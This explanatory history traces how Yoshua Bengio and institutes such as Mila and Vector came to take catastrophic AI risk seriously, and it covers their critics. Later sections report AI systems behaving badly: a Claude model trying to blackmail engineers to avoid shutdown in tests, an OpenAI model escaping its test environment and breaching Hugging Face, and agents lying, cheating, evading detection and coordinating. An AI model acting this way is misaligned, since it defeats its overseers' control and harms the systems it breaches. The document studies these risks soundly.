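# How leading deep learning research institutes came to take catastrophic AI risk seriously

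## How academic deep learning discussed AI's harms before 2022

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Engineers connect layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network performs a task well. The method came out of universities, but companies now do much of the work. A few university departments and non-profit institutes with many deep learning researchers still train many of the field's scientists and employ some of its founders. Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of California, Berkeley are among the best known of these research hubs.

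Until about 2022, researchers at these hubs who discussed AI's harms usually meant biased decisions, lost privacy, lost jobs or autonomous weapons. Since then, some of the most eminent have warned that people could lose control of AI altogether, which could kill as many people as a nuclear war or more. Others, with the same training and often the same teachers, think the warning is mistaken.

### A small group and the institutes that grew from it

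Neural networks were unfashionable for much of their history. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist most closely identified with them, joined the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a government-backed funder of research, in 1987, soon after he moved to the University of Toronto. In 2004 he and several colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural networks, which Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). CIFAR's investment was small, at $2.5 million over five years (Hemmadi, 2023, *Rogue to vogue*, a history of Canadian AI).

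From 2005 the programme ran a week-long summer school in Toronto, with 28 places in its first year, where the members' students got to know one another. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, attended it. People outside the programme were less welcoming of neural networks. Hugo Larochelle, then a doctoral student of Bengio's, told Hemmadi that a reviewer of his first paper on deep learning had found the ideas interesting, but "it's using neural networks, so no thank you".

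Opinion turned in favour of deep learning in October 2012, when Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, won ImageNet, a photo-classification contest, with a deep neural network. Google bought the trio's company the following March, reportedly for US$44 million, and over the next few years Google, Apple and Microsoft hired many of the young researchers around them. By the time Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, deep learning dominated AI research.

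To keep the researchers it still had, Canada's federal government promoted a new C$125 million Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, led by CIFAR, on 30 March 2017, the day the Vector Institute launched (Department of Finance Canada, *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The money supported three institutes. Vector was new, with Hinton as a co-founder and chief scientific adviser. Bengio had started Mila as a laboratory in 1993, and by its own account it expanded in 2017 through a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Mila now has more than 1,200 researchers and over 140 professors. Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton, could draw on the University of Alberta's strength in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The strategy also created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts for which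 only the three institutes can nominate candidates, and by 2023 there were more than 120 of them.

A 2018 copy of CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists four goals. Three concern researchers and research centres, and the fourth is "thought leadership on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications" of AI. None mentions systems that people might be unable to control. Yet the strategy's scientific advisory committee included Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival. LeCun also sat on the committee.

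### Two ideas of what could go wrong

The ethics and fairness framing of AI's harms focuses on bias, discrimination, privacy, accountability and concentrated power in systems already in use. A typical example is lending software that rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, through misuse or accident. Existential risk is the possibility of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a hundred million people, so such a disaster would be catastrophic but not existential. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It is one of several routes to catastrophe; another is a terrorist designing a pathogen with the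 help of an AI system that remains under human control.

Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI. The term could in principle cover everything above, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that it should, including bias and privacy. They also show that researchers in the field tend to use the term only for catastrophic harm from future systems, and most of the people in this history used it that way.

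The case that AI discriminates and the case that people could lose control of it rest on different kinds of argument. To show that a lender's software discriminates, a researcher needs the software, some applicants and a definition of fairness, which is contentious because some fairness criteria cannot all hold at once. The argument for loss of control depends on claims about systems that did not exist in 2018 or 2020. In the usual version, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise, more capable systems acquire more agency, meaning the ability to take long sequences of actions towards a distant goal without supervision. Designers specify goals imperfectly; programs trained to play games, for example, have learned to raise their scores by exploiting loopholes instead of playing as intended. Since resources help with nearly any goal, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason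 to gather them at people's expense. Someone can accept that designers specify goals badly, which laboratories can demonstrate, and still doubt that capability brings agency, or that the errors would be too large to correct in time.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice.

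### Fairness gets a conference and a form to fill in

Machine learning researchers rarely chose to write about harm of any sort. *Automating Ambiguity*, a 2022 work on the pitfalls of AI, includes an annotation of 100 highly cited machine learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. One paper discussed negative impacts, a second mentioned the possibility, and the other 98 did neither.

Researchers who did write about AI's harms met through work on fairness. A full conference, FAT* (2018), grew out of a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning that had run for more than four years. The organisers expected over 450 people at New York University's law school that February, including lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Journalists had helped to build this audience, and Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry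 in AI Research*, particularly credit an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequalities in software that American courts used in pretrial detention. The conference took its present name, FAccT, just after its 2020 meeting, according to ACM FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters*. Montreal also had its own set of ethical principles for AI, the Montreal Declaration.

In 2021, Dean and colleagues, three of the four at Berkeley, called AI safety a "nascent research community." It had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the large general conferences.

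In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of the papers in effect opted out, as did 25% of the theory papers. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "bias" and "biases" a combined 641 times, "fairness" 243 times and "safety" 202 times.

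Word counts are a crude measure because "safety" can mean almost anything. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements and drew their categories from the text. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Loss of control did not come up often enough to get its own category. Statements that linked robustness to safety were about machines such as self-driving cars. The longest broader impact statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT was developed from. Ashurst and colleagues single out its discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use.

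The statements are a fair record of which harms came to mind when busy people had to name some, and catastrophe was not prominent among them. They are weaker evidence of what researchers thought about AI in general, because the organisers had asked about the consequences of each paper. Someone who had found a better way to remove noise from photographs had no reason to bring up catastrophe. Most authors in a small survey had also spent under two hours on the task. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist question about negative impacts.

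### Where people did worry about loss of control

Most early arguments about the dangers of superintelligent AI came from outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was arguing by 2001 that a superintelligent machine would be friendly or hostile depending on the goals its makers gave it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge took it up. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, criticises this literature for treating hostile AI as a technical failure and not examining the economic system around it. The criticism has some merit, but treating the problem as technical meant that engineers could work on it.

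"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five safety problems that could be studied as ordinary machine learning. The first was side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its goal leaves out vases. The second was reward hacking, such as the robot switching off its camera so that it sees no mess. The other three were how to supervise a system whose work people cannot check at every step, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable when conditions differ from those in training. The paper treated all five as problems of accidents in real systems, so a student could work on any of them without holding a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

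OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, but few universities worked on catastrophic AI risk. The main exception was Berkeley, where Stuart Russell had been warning about it for years.

### Why most academics set the subject aside

Human-level AI seemed a long way off. In a 2012–13 survey cited by Pueyo, the median expert estimate gave it even odds of arriving by 2040. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used survey results to argue that Bostrom's fears were misplaced. Allan Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being near. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) retell the exchange in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* and think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. That seems right, so a researcher who had set the risk aside only because human-level AI seemed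 distant would have reason to reconsider once it seemed closer.

Ng, the early member of the CIFAR programme, gave a different reason. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody could work on productively because nobody had set foot on the planet. His objection was about method, since nobody knew how the dangerous systems would be built and researchers in an experimental science therefore had nothing to test. "Concrete Problems" was in part an answer to this objection, though a sceptic could fairly reply that its example of a robot breaking a vase is poor evidence about a superintelligent robot.

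The low status of work on long-term AI risk is harder to document than researchers' forecasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe hostility between two camps. People who worked on present harms called the long-term concerns overblown and a distraction, while some on the long-term side considered their problem far more important than everyone else's. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which urged the camps to cooperate on policy, still found a "fuzzy split" between them. A doctoral student in 2018 who wanted to work on loss of control had few possible supervisors, no conference, and a literature whose best-known texts came from a philosopher and a man without a degree. This probably put some people off. It is much harder to establish how many academics privately took the idea more seriously than they let on.

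### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three explanations

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of writing. OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Researchers in Montreal, Toronto, Berkeley and Beijing learned of each release within the same few days, so both releases were shocks common to all the hubs.

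One explanation for what followed, capability surprise, is that researchers changed their minds because models did things they had thought were decades away. If so, researchers with no connection to one another should have changed their views at about the same time, soon after particular models appeared. Those who had thought human-level AI was furthest off should have changed their views the most, and those who were already worried should have hardly changed theirs.

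If peer influence explains the shift, researchers changed their minds, or felt free to speak, because their teachers, students and colleagues did, and concern should have spread along those ties with some delay. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had belonged to the same CIFAR programme since its early years, so on the simplest version of this explanation all three should have moved together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, so many fairness researchers would have had little day-to-day contact with anyone who feared loss of control. However, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had touched on both subjects. Close colleagues also tend to try the same new model in the same week, so what looks like influence may be shared surprise at the model.

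The remaining candidate explanation is funding and policy incentives. If it is right, grants, posts or government attention should have come before researchers' interest in catastrophic risk. Canada's 2017 strategy is a useful baseline because its money arrived more than five years before ChatGPT and its stated purpose was to build up talent, with ethics as a secondary concern. Incentives can also discourage researchers from discussing some risks. In the *Automating Ambiguity* sample, the share of papers with ties to big technology companies rose more than fivefold between the two periods, to 58%. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have had reason to focus on risks that did not threaten their own or their organisations' interests.

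Such silence makes it hard to date a change of mind. A signature or an interview, if sincere, shows that someone held a belief by that date, but not when they formed it. Two researchers who reached the same view years apart might sign the same letter on the same day if both had been waiting for a respected colleague to speak first.

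## Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio's opinions are easier to date than most researchers', because he gave interviews about AI risk long before the subject worried him. In August 2023 he described how his view had changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, and he has told the story several times since. Readers can check these accounts against what he said in the earlier interviews.

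### What he thought before ChatGPT

In January 2016, Knight asked Bengio whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing (*Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight 2016). Bengio replied that some people were "grossly overestimating" its progress. He said that a learning program does improve itself, but very slowly, from millions of examples and in specialised ways. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He also said that machines could not yet read a paragraph and then answer any question about it in a reasonable way, which was his test for whether a machine understood language. Nor could they reason, and he thought researchers would have to combine reasoning with deep learning to make much progress.

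A user called V_V (2016) posted *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. V_V took the interview as a sign that Bengio had joined Ng and LeCun among the public sceptics. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, disagreed. He wrote that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue", as had LeCun and Ng.

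A year later Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI and signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 commitments that came out of it. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, he agreed when Conn (2017) suggested that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference. He called a talk by Stuart Russell "pretty inspiring" and said the meeting had helped him with a grant, since he had not really known the safety community before. One principle was that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems share human values. Bengio thought "assured" was too strong because perfect alignment might be impossible, a doubt he expressed almost six years before ChatGPT.

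Bengio's early public work on AI's harms mostly fits the ethics and fairness framing instead. He writes in his essay that he had been a pure scientist for most of the time since 1986, looking for a few simple principles that could explain intelligence, and had given little thought to misuse because his results were so far from human abilities. That changed when companies began to deploy deep learning widely. He started a discussion with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities about ethical and legal limits on AI, which led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–18. From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, a body set up by governments, and he then worked with UNESCO on gaps in AI governance. At the time, he thought society needed adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal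 autonomous weapons.

In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on how people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He writes that he followed the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him or his career. He carried on as before, partly because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also expected society to benefit from AI long before any danger arrived. And he thought nobody could design safety mechanisms for human-level AI yet, because it would probably look very different from current systems, an argument close to Ng's objection about overpopulation on Mars.

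His comments from 2019 match this description fairly well. When Russell and LeCun argued on Facebook that September about losing control of AI, Bengio mostly moderated. He wrote that nobody could be sure of solving the problem of misaligned goals, but that it seemed reasonable to expect a solution. He wrote that machines capable of posing this problem were not coming soon, though he thought it was not too early to start thinking about the subject.

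### The missing ingredients

Psychologists sometimes divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "system 1", used for tasks like recognising a face, and a slow, deliberate "system 2", used for tasks like long division. Bengio thought neural networks were good at system 1 thinking but bad at system 2 thinking. He had spent much of the previous decade trying to give them system 2 abilities, and had argued in his papers that existing networks lacked some of what this required.

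When ChatGPT came out, he therefore looked for its failures. He found some incoherent answers and took them as a sign that it was still far from system 2. Within a month or two, though, he grew more and more impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were more or less passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in written conversation. In most cases, ChatGPT also at least appeared to reason. It nearly met the standard for understanding language that he had given Knight in 2016.

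GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and its reasoning was visibly better. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mostly used more computing power and trained the model for longer or on more and better data. This was an educated guess, because OpenAI had not published the details. If he was right, these changes were partly closing a gap that he had expected to require new ideas.

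In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he also published in 2023, Bengio agrees that AI systems were still missing fundamental pieces, so he did not expect scale alone to be enough. However, he had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply those pieces. He therefore had less reason to suppose that finding them would take decades than most people who thought something was missing.

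Bengio's forecast for human-level AI moved from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. The figures in his FAQ are slightly different, with an old range of 20 to 100 years and a 95% interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. Bengio saw little difference between human-level and superhuman AI here, because he accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a human-level system would surpass people almost automatically by running on digital hardware. His confidence is harder to defend. A 95% interval from about 2028 to 2043 leaves very little room for a later date, yet he concedes in the same FAQ that superhuman AI "could still be decades in the future". He was probably less sure of his new forecast than he was that the old one was wrong.

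His concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and he signed the March 2023 open letter in favor of more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4. The first reason he gives for signing is the risk of misuse. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and someone could cheaply retrain a harmless one for malicious ends or turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet, as had already been done with a program called AutoGPT. He then read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

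### The reasoning in the FAQ

The FAQ consists of 22 objections with Bengio's answers, and he says he wrote it partly in the hope that someone would convince him not to worry. It starts with a poll. Bengio asks readers to put a probability on four statements, assuming that society brings in no relevant regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price that a midsize company can afford.
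- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

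The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who puts A at 50%, B and C at 30% each and D at 80% gets 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.2, or about 5%. Lowering D to 50% raises the result to about 13%. The poll helps two people find out where they disagree. A person who thinks superhuman AI is a century away will give a low A, and one who trusts the police, the army and rival AI systems to cope will give a high D.

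Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is true only if each individual user is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The chance that somebody does is about 63%, and limiting access to a thousand people reduces it to 0.1%. If each user has a one-in-ten-thousand chance instead, a disaster is practically certain with a million users and still about 10% likely with a thousand.

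Much of the FAQ defends C, the step that sceptics in machine learning most often reject. One objection is that a superhuman system would understand what people want and would therefore be aligned. Bengio answers that a system can understand an intention without acting on it, much as a company can understand the purpose of a law and still look for loopholes. Writing down the right goal does not solve the problem either, because a measure that tracks what people care about tends to stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Whatever its goal, a system also has a reason to gather resources and stay switched on, so self-preservation can emerge without anyone programming it.

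In 2023, Bengio was already fairly confident that people could build a safe superhuman "oracle", a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. But someone else could easily write a program around the oracle that asks it what to do next and then carries out the answer. AutoGPT had done this with ChatGPT. Bengio therefore thinks that a technical method for making AI safe would not be enough without rules about who may build and use the most powerful systems.

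Several of his answers are about how to act when nobody knows the odds. He distinguishes unlikely scenarios from those that are broadly plausible but uncertain in their details, and argues that the second kind calls for investigation. The essay makes a similar point with a story about the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard on how to act, but accepts that scientists should not claim what they cannot support. Precaution can also do serious harm, and his imaginary opponent gives the example of a government that watches every keyboard to prevent extinction. Bengio replies that protecting democracy is itself part of reducing the risk, since authoritarian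 governments lack the checks that catch bad decisions. His reply is a reason to regulate carefully, but it leaves open how much freedom or progress is worth giving up for a small reduction in risk.

Bengio denies that anyone has to choose between addressing AI's present harms and preventing a catastrophe. He compares the issue to climate change, where today's droughts are no reason to ignore future sea-level rise. He argues that audits, oversight and testing would help with both discrimination and catastrophe, and he treats biased software as another example of a system whose goals do not match society's. His work on the Montreal Declaration gave him some authority on the subject.

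Bengio has since become less willing to put numbers on the danger. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, the host Rob Wiblin recalled that Bengio had put the probability of doom at 20% in 2023 and asked whether it had gone up or down. Bengio declined to give a number because he has no scientific data to calculate one. He said it might be small or large, but the whole range was too high for him.

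### What he cites now

In 2023 Bengio could cite theory, examples from games and a few amateur experiments with AutoGPT. Laboratory tests then gave him more evidence. In *Introducing LawZero* (2025), he wrote that he was founding the non-profit safety laboratory in response to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in the most advanced models. Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude model, which in some test scenarios tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

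In summer 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of other platforms, according to Riehl's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Similar disclosures followed. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio describes agents that broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

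He explains this behaviour through the two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate human writing, and since people write in pursuit of their own goals, it picks up patterns of goal-seeking. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded partly for pleasing human raters, and flattering or deceiving them can work as well as telling the truth. A more capable system will find more of the reward-earning actions that its makers failed to rule out. Agents with overlapping goals can also benefit from cooperating. If these hypotheses, as Bengio calls them, are right, such behaviour could get more severe as models improve, unless companies change how they train them.

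The incidents are good evidence for something like C in the 2023 poll. Companies gave agents ordinary tasks, and the agents did things that would have been crimes if people had done them. The evidence for self-preservation is weaker, since an agent that breaks out to cheat on a test is mainly trying to get a better score. The incidents also provide little evidence about D. People noticed the breaches and no catastrophe followed, though a more capable system might have been harder to notice or stop.

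Bengio raised the incidents at the United Nations Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared way of reporting incidents.

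On 8 October the publication Transformer printed an open letter from Bengio (2026) to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He urged those who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced models. He thinks safety teams there are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects each company's argument that it must win the race because only it would behave responsibly, and he does not expect governments to regulate in time. He concedes that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Some insiders will reply that leaving would put the most powerful systems in the hands of colleagues who care less about safety. It is hard to know who is right without knowing how often safety staff change a company's decisions.

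Five days later he and Hinton were among more than 400 scientists who signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards and record failures. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft it, told Riehl that the authors had consulted people in both AI and computer security.

Over the same year Bengio became more hopeful about the technical problem. He told Goldman in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", because his work at LawZero had convinced him that people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this optimism. By April, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he thought a dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control. The October letter expresses alarm about the companies,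 but also more confidence than ever that AI can remain under human control.

### How the story has changed in the telling

Bengio's accounts agree on the main events but differ in emphasis. In the 2023 essay, he described changing his mind over months, mainly because he had revised his forecast. He also described psychological influences, writing that he had been "looking the other way" about misuse and catastrophe, that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild, and that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his judgement. But he presented his earlier beliefs about timing as sincere.

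By 2026 he was treating those beliefs more as excuses. He told Goldman that "motivated cognition" keeps people from having thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, and that this had been true of his own research until it "exploded in my face thinking about my children". He told Wiblin that he had known about loss of control for more than a decade, from the safety literature and from Krueger, but had been "hiding behind" the belief that it was far off. He had wanted to feel good about his work, and he thought it took love for his children to overcome that wish because reason alone was too weak. In the October letter he blames "motivated reasoning" and moves the decision to ChatGPT's release. His account there leaves out GPT-4 and system 2, which took up much of his 2023 explanation.

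The earlier version deserves more weight as a record of events because he wrote it within a year and included unflattering details, such as that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes. The 2016 interview also suggests that his old reasons were sincere. They were specific, and much of the field shared them. Machines could not yet answer questions about a paragraph, which was a fair reason to think human-level AI was far away. Motivated reasoning may still have played a part, and could explain why he never asked what would follow if the forecast was wrong.

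Bengio's later accounts were also meant to persuade. In the October letter, he asks people to give up well-paid work they believe in and invites them to join efforts like LawZero, which needs staff. An author who says he fooled himself in the same way is more persuasive than one who only tells them they are wrong.

Wiblin questioned such explanations more generally, because people who dismiss AI risk also use them, saying that safety researchers have read too much science fiction or need to believe their work is important. He finds this neither credible nor persuasive. Bengio agreed that people must answer each argument on its merits. Wanting to feel good about his work could have biased him before 2023, when he was building AI, and could bias him now that he is trying to fix it.

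### What changed his mind?

The timing best fits the explanation that Bengio changed his mind because AI's progress surprised him. Krueger was arguing with him about the risk by 2016, Russell impressed him in 2017, and he read a book-length case for concern in 2019, but he kept working to make AI more capable. He signed the letter after GPT-4 appeared, within about four months of ChatGPT's release. He had also been among those who thought human-level AI was furthest away, so he had to revise his expectations a lot.

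Without the earlier conversations, though, the models might have affected Bengio differently. The argument for loss of control rests on two claims: that very capable systems with slightly wrong goals would be hard to stop, and that such systems could arrive soon. Colleagues had introduced Bengio to the first claim years before seeing the models persuaded him of the second. A researcher who had never taken the first claim seriously could have looked at GPT-4 and been delighted. Peer influence therefore partly explains his conclusion, though not its timing.

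It is harder to say how much particular people mattered. The essay thanks 15 people, including Krueger, but does not describe what any of them contributed. Bengio credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge, but that was in May 2023, after Bengio had signed the letter, so it can only have strengthened a concern he already had. Krueger's comment from 2016 is more valuable because he wrote it at the time. But he reported that LeCun had moved as well, and LeCun later saw the same models as Bengio and, as Goldman notes, still does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks, so neither hearing the argument nor seeing the models was enough on its own to change someone's mind.

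Money is a poor explanation for the timing of Bengio's change of mind. A 2017 grant gave him some contact with the safety community, but his research did not change direction. He founded LawZero two years after he changed his mind. In 2023 the change mainly had drawbacks for him, since, as he told the BBC that May, he had built his career and identity around the idea that his work was useful to society.

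The emotional explanation is difficult to test. Bengio had children long before 2022, so his love for them cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind that winter. His grandchild was born around the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, and nobody can separate the effects of the two events. The technical explanation also has a gap. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Krueger wrote on LessWrong about two years later that it had changed some people's views somewhat, but Bengio's essay does not mention it. Perhaps GPT-3 left him unmoved because its mistakes were still easy to expose. Or perhaps his view had begun to shift earlier than he remembers, and ChatGPT's release later gave him a convenient date for the change.

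How much Bengio's forecast changed depends on his memory of it. The 2016 and 2017 interviews contain no forecast in years. He gave both versions of his old estimate, "decades to centuries" and 20 to 100 years, in 2023, after he had abandoned it.

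## Mila: disagreement, hiring and the founding of LawZero

David Krueger arrived in Bengio's laboratory in 2013 already worried that AI could cause human extinction. The year before, he had watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning and concluded that the method might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. In testimony to Canada's parliament, Krueger said he had hoped the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

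Krueger was a campaigner when he testified, and some of the events he described were a decade old. His own career suggests that the taboo had limits. By his account, he raised the subject every chance he got and had discussed it with Bengio several times by 2016. The University of Cambridge hired him as an assistant professor before ChatGPT came out, although he was open about working on alignment. Less confident students may well have kept quiet and left no record of it.

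At Cambridge, Krueger said he did not expect anyone to solve alignment well enough to make very advanced AI safe. He thought people would therefore have to agree not to build certain systems, and that such an agreement would need support from academics who were not yet convinced. In 2023 he initiated the statement on extinction risk that Bengio and Hinton signed.

David Krueger returned to Montreal in late 2024 as a professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila. He then received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which comes with five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). Mila's announcement, *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, describes his work as helping to reduce existential risks, "including the risk of human extinction". Candidates need an institute's nomination, so Mila chose to nominate him.

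Mila's professors largely choose their own research, and some had publicly opposed the statement that Krueger started, so one appointment does not show that views had changed across the institute.

### The case against a "global priority"

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. It called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That summer three Mila researchers and a Google vice-president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, replied in the magazine Noema. The Mila researchers were Blake Richards, who works on computer science and neuroscience at McGill, and the mathematician Guillaume Lajoie and computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar, both at the Université de Montréal.

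In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally kill millions of people, for example if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. They think flawed, fairly stupid systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. They also accept that a superintelligent AI acting on its own could in theory cause human extinction, but they consider this very unlikely.

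Richards and colleagues argue that intelligence does not decide whether one species wipes out another, in response to people who fear superintelligence and often point out that humans have wiped out less intelligent species. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. One species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. AI could do none of these by itself, they argue. It relies on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, so a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep them alive. It cannot hunt anyone unless people give it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build.

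For AI to manage without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip-making and power plant construction. Richards and colleagues called the major steps in this process "checkpoints", at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. They expected it to take a long time because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.

They also argue that a threat as vivid as extinction could distract governments, which can pass only so many laws a year, from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs. Some remedies might also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense as a way to stop an autonomous system from spreading out of human control, but it could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because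 hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They say that treating one harm as infinite can justify ignoring every other problem.

In interviews that September, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar said they did not object to research on extinction risk. Richards thought it was great that people worked on it, held conferences and received grants. He objected to treating it like global warming, with massive government spending and every researcher expected to think about it. He would have supported the statement if it had called extinction from AI something researchers needed to consider. Sridhar feared that people and money would move from a broad community that included ethicists to a narrower, more mathematical one. Lajoie complained that when he called extinction unlikely, people tended to bring up other terrible outcomes, as if he had denied those too.

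These positions are closer to Bengio's than the essay's title suggests. The three suggested that the two camps could lobby together for audits of AI systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Bengio favoured both measures. They and Bengio differed more over what the new models showed. Richards thought people who had recently become worried were reading too much into their own surprise. He also distrusted confidence intervals around AI forecasts, and compared them to polling palaeontologists about a dinosaur's colour when none of them has any real evidence. Bengio had published such an interval that same year, but he later gave much the same reason for not estimating the probability of catastrophe.

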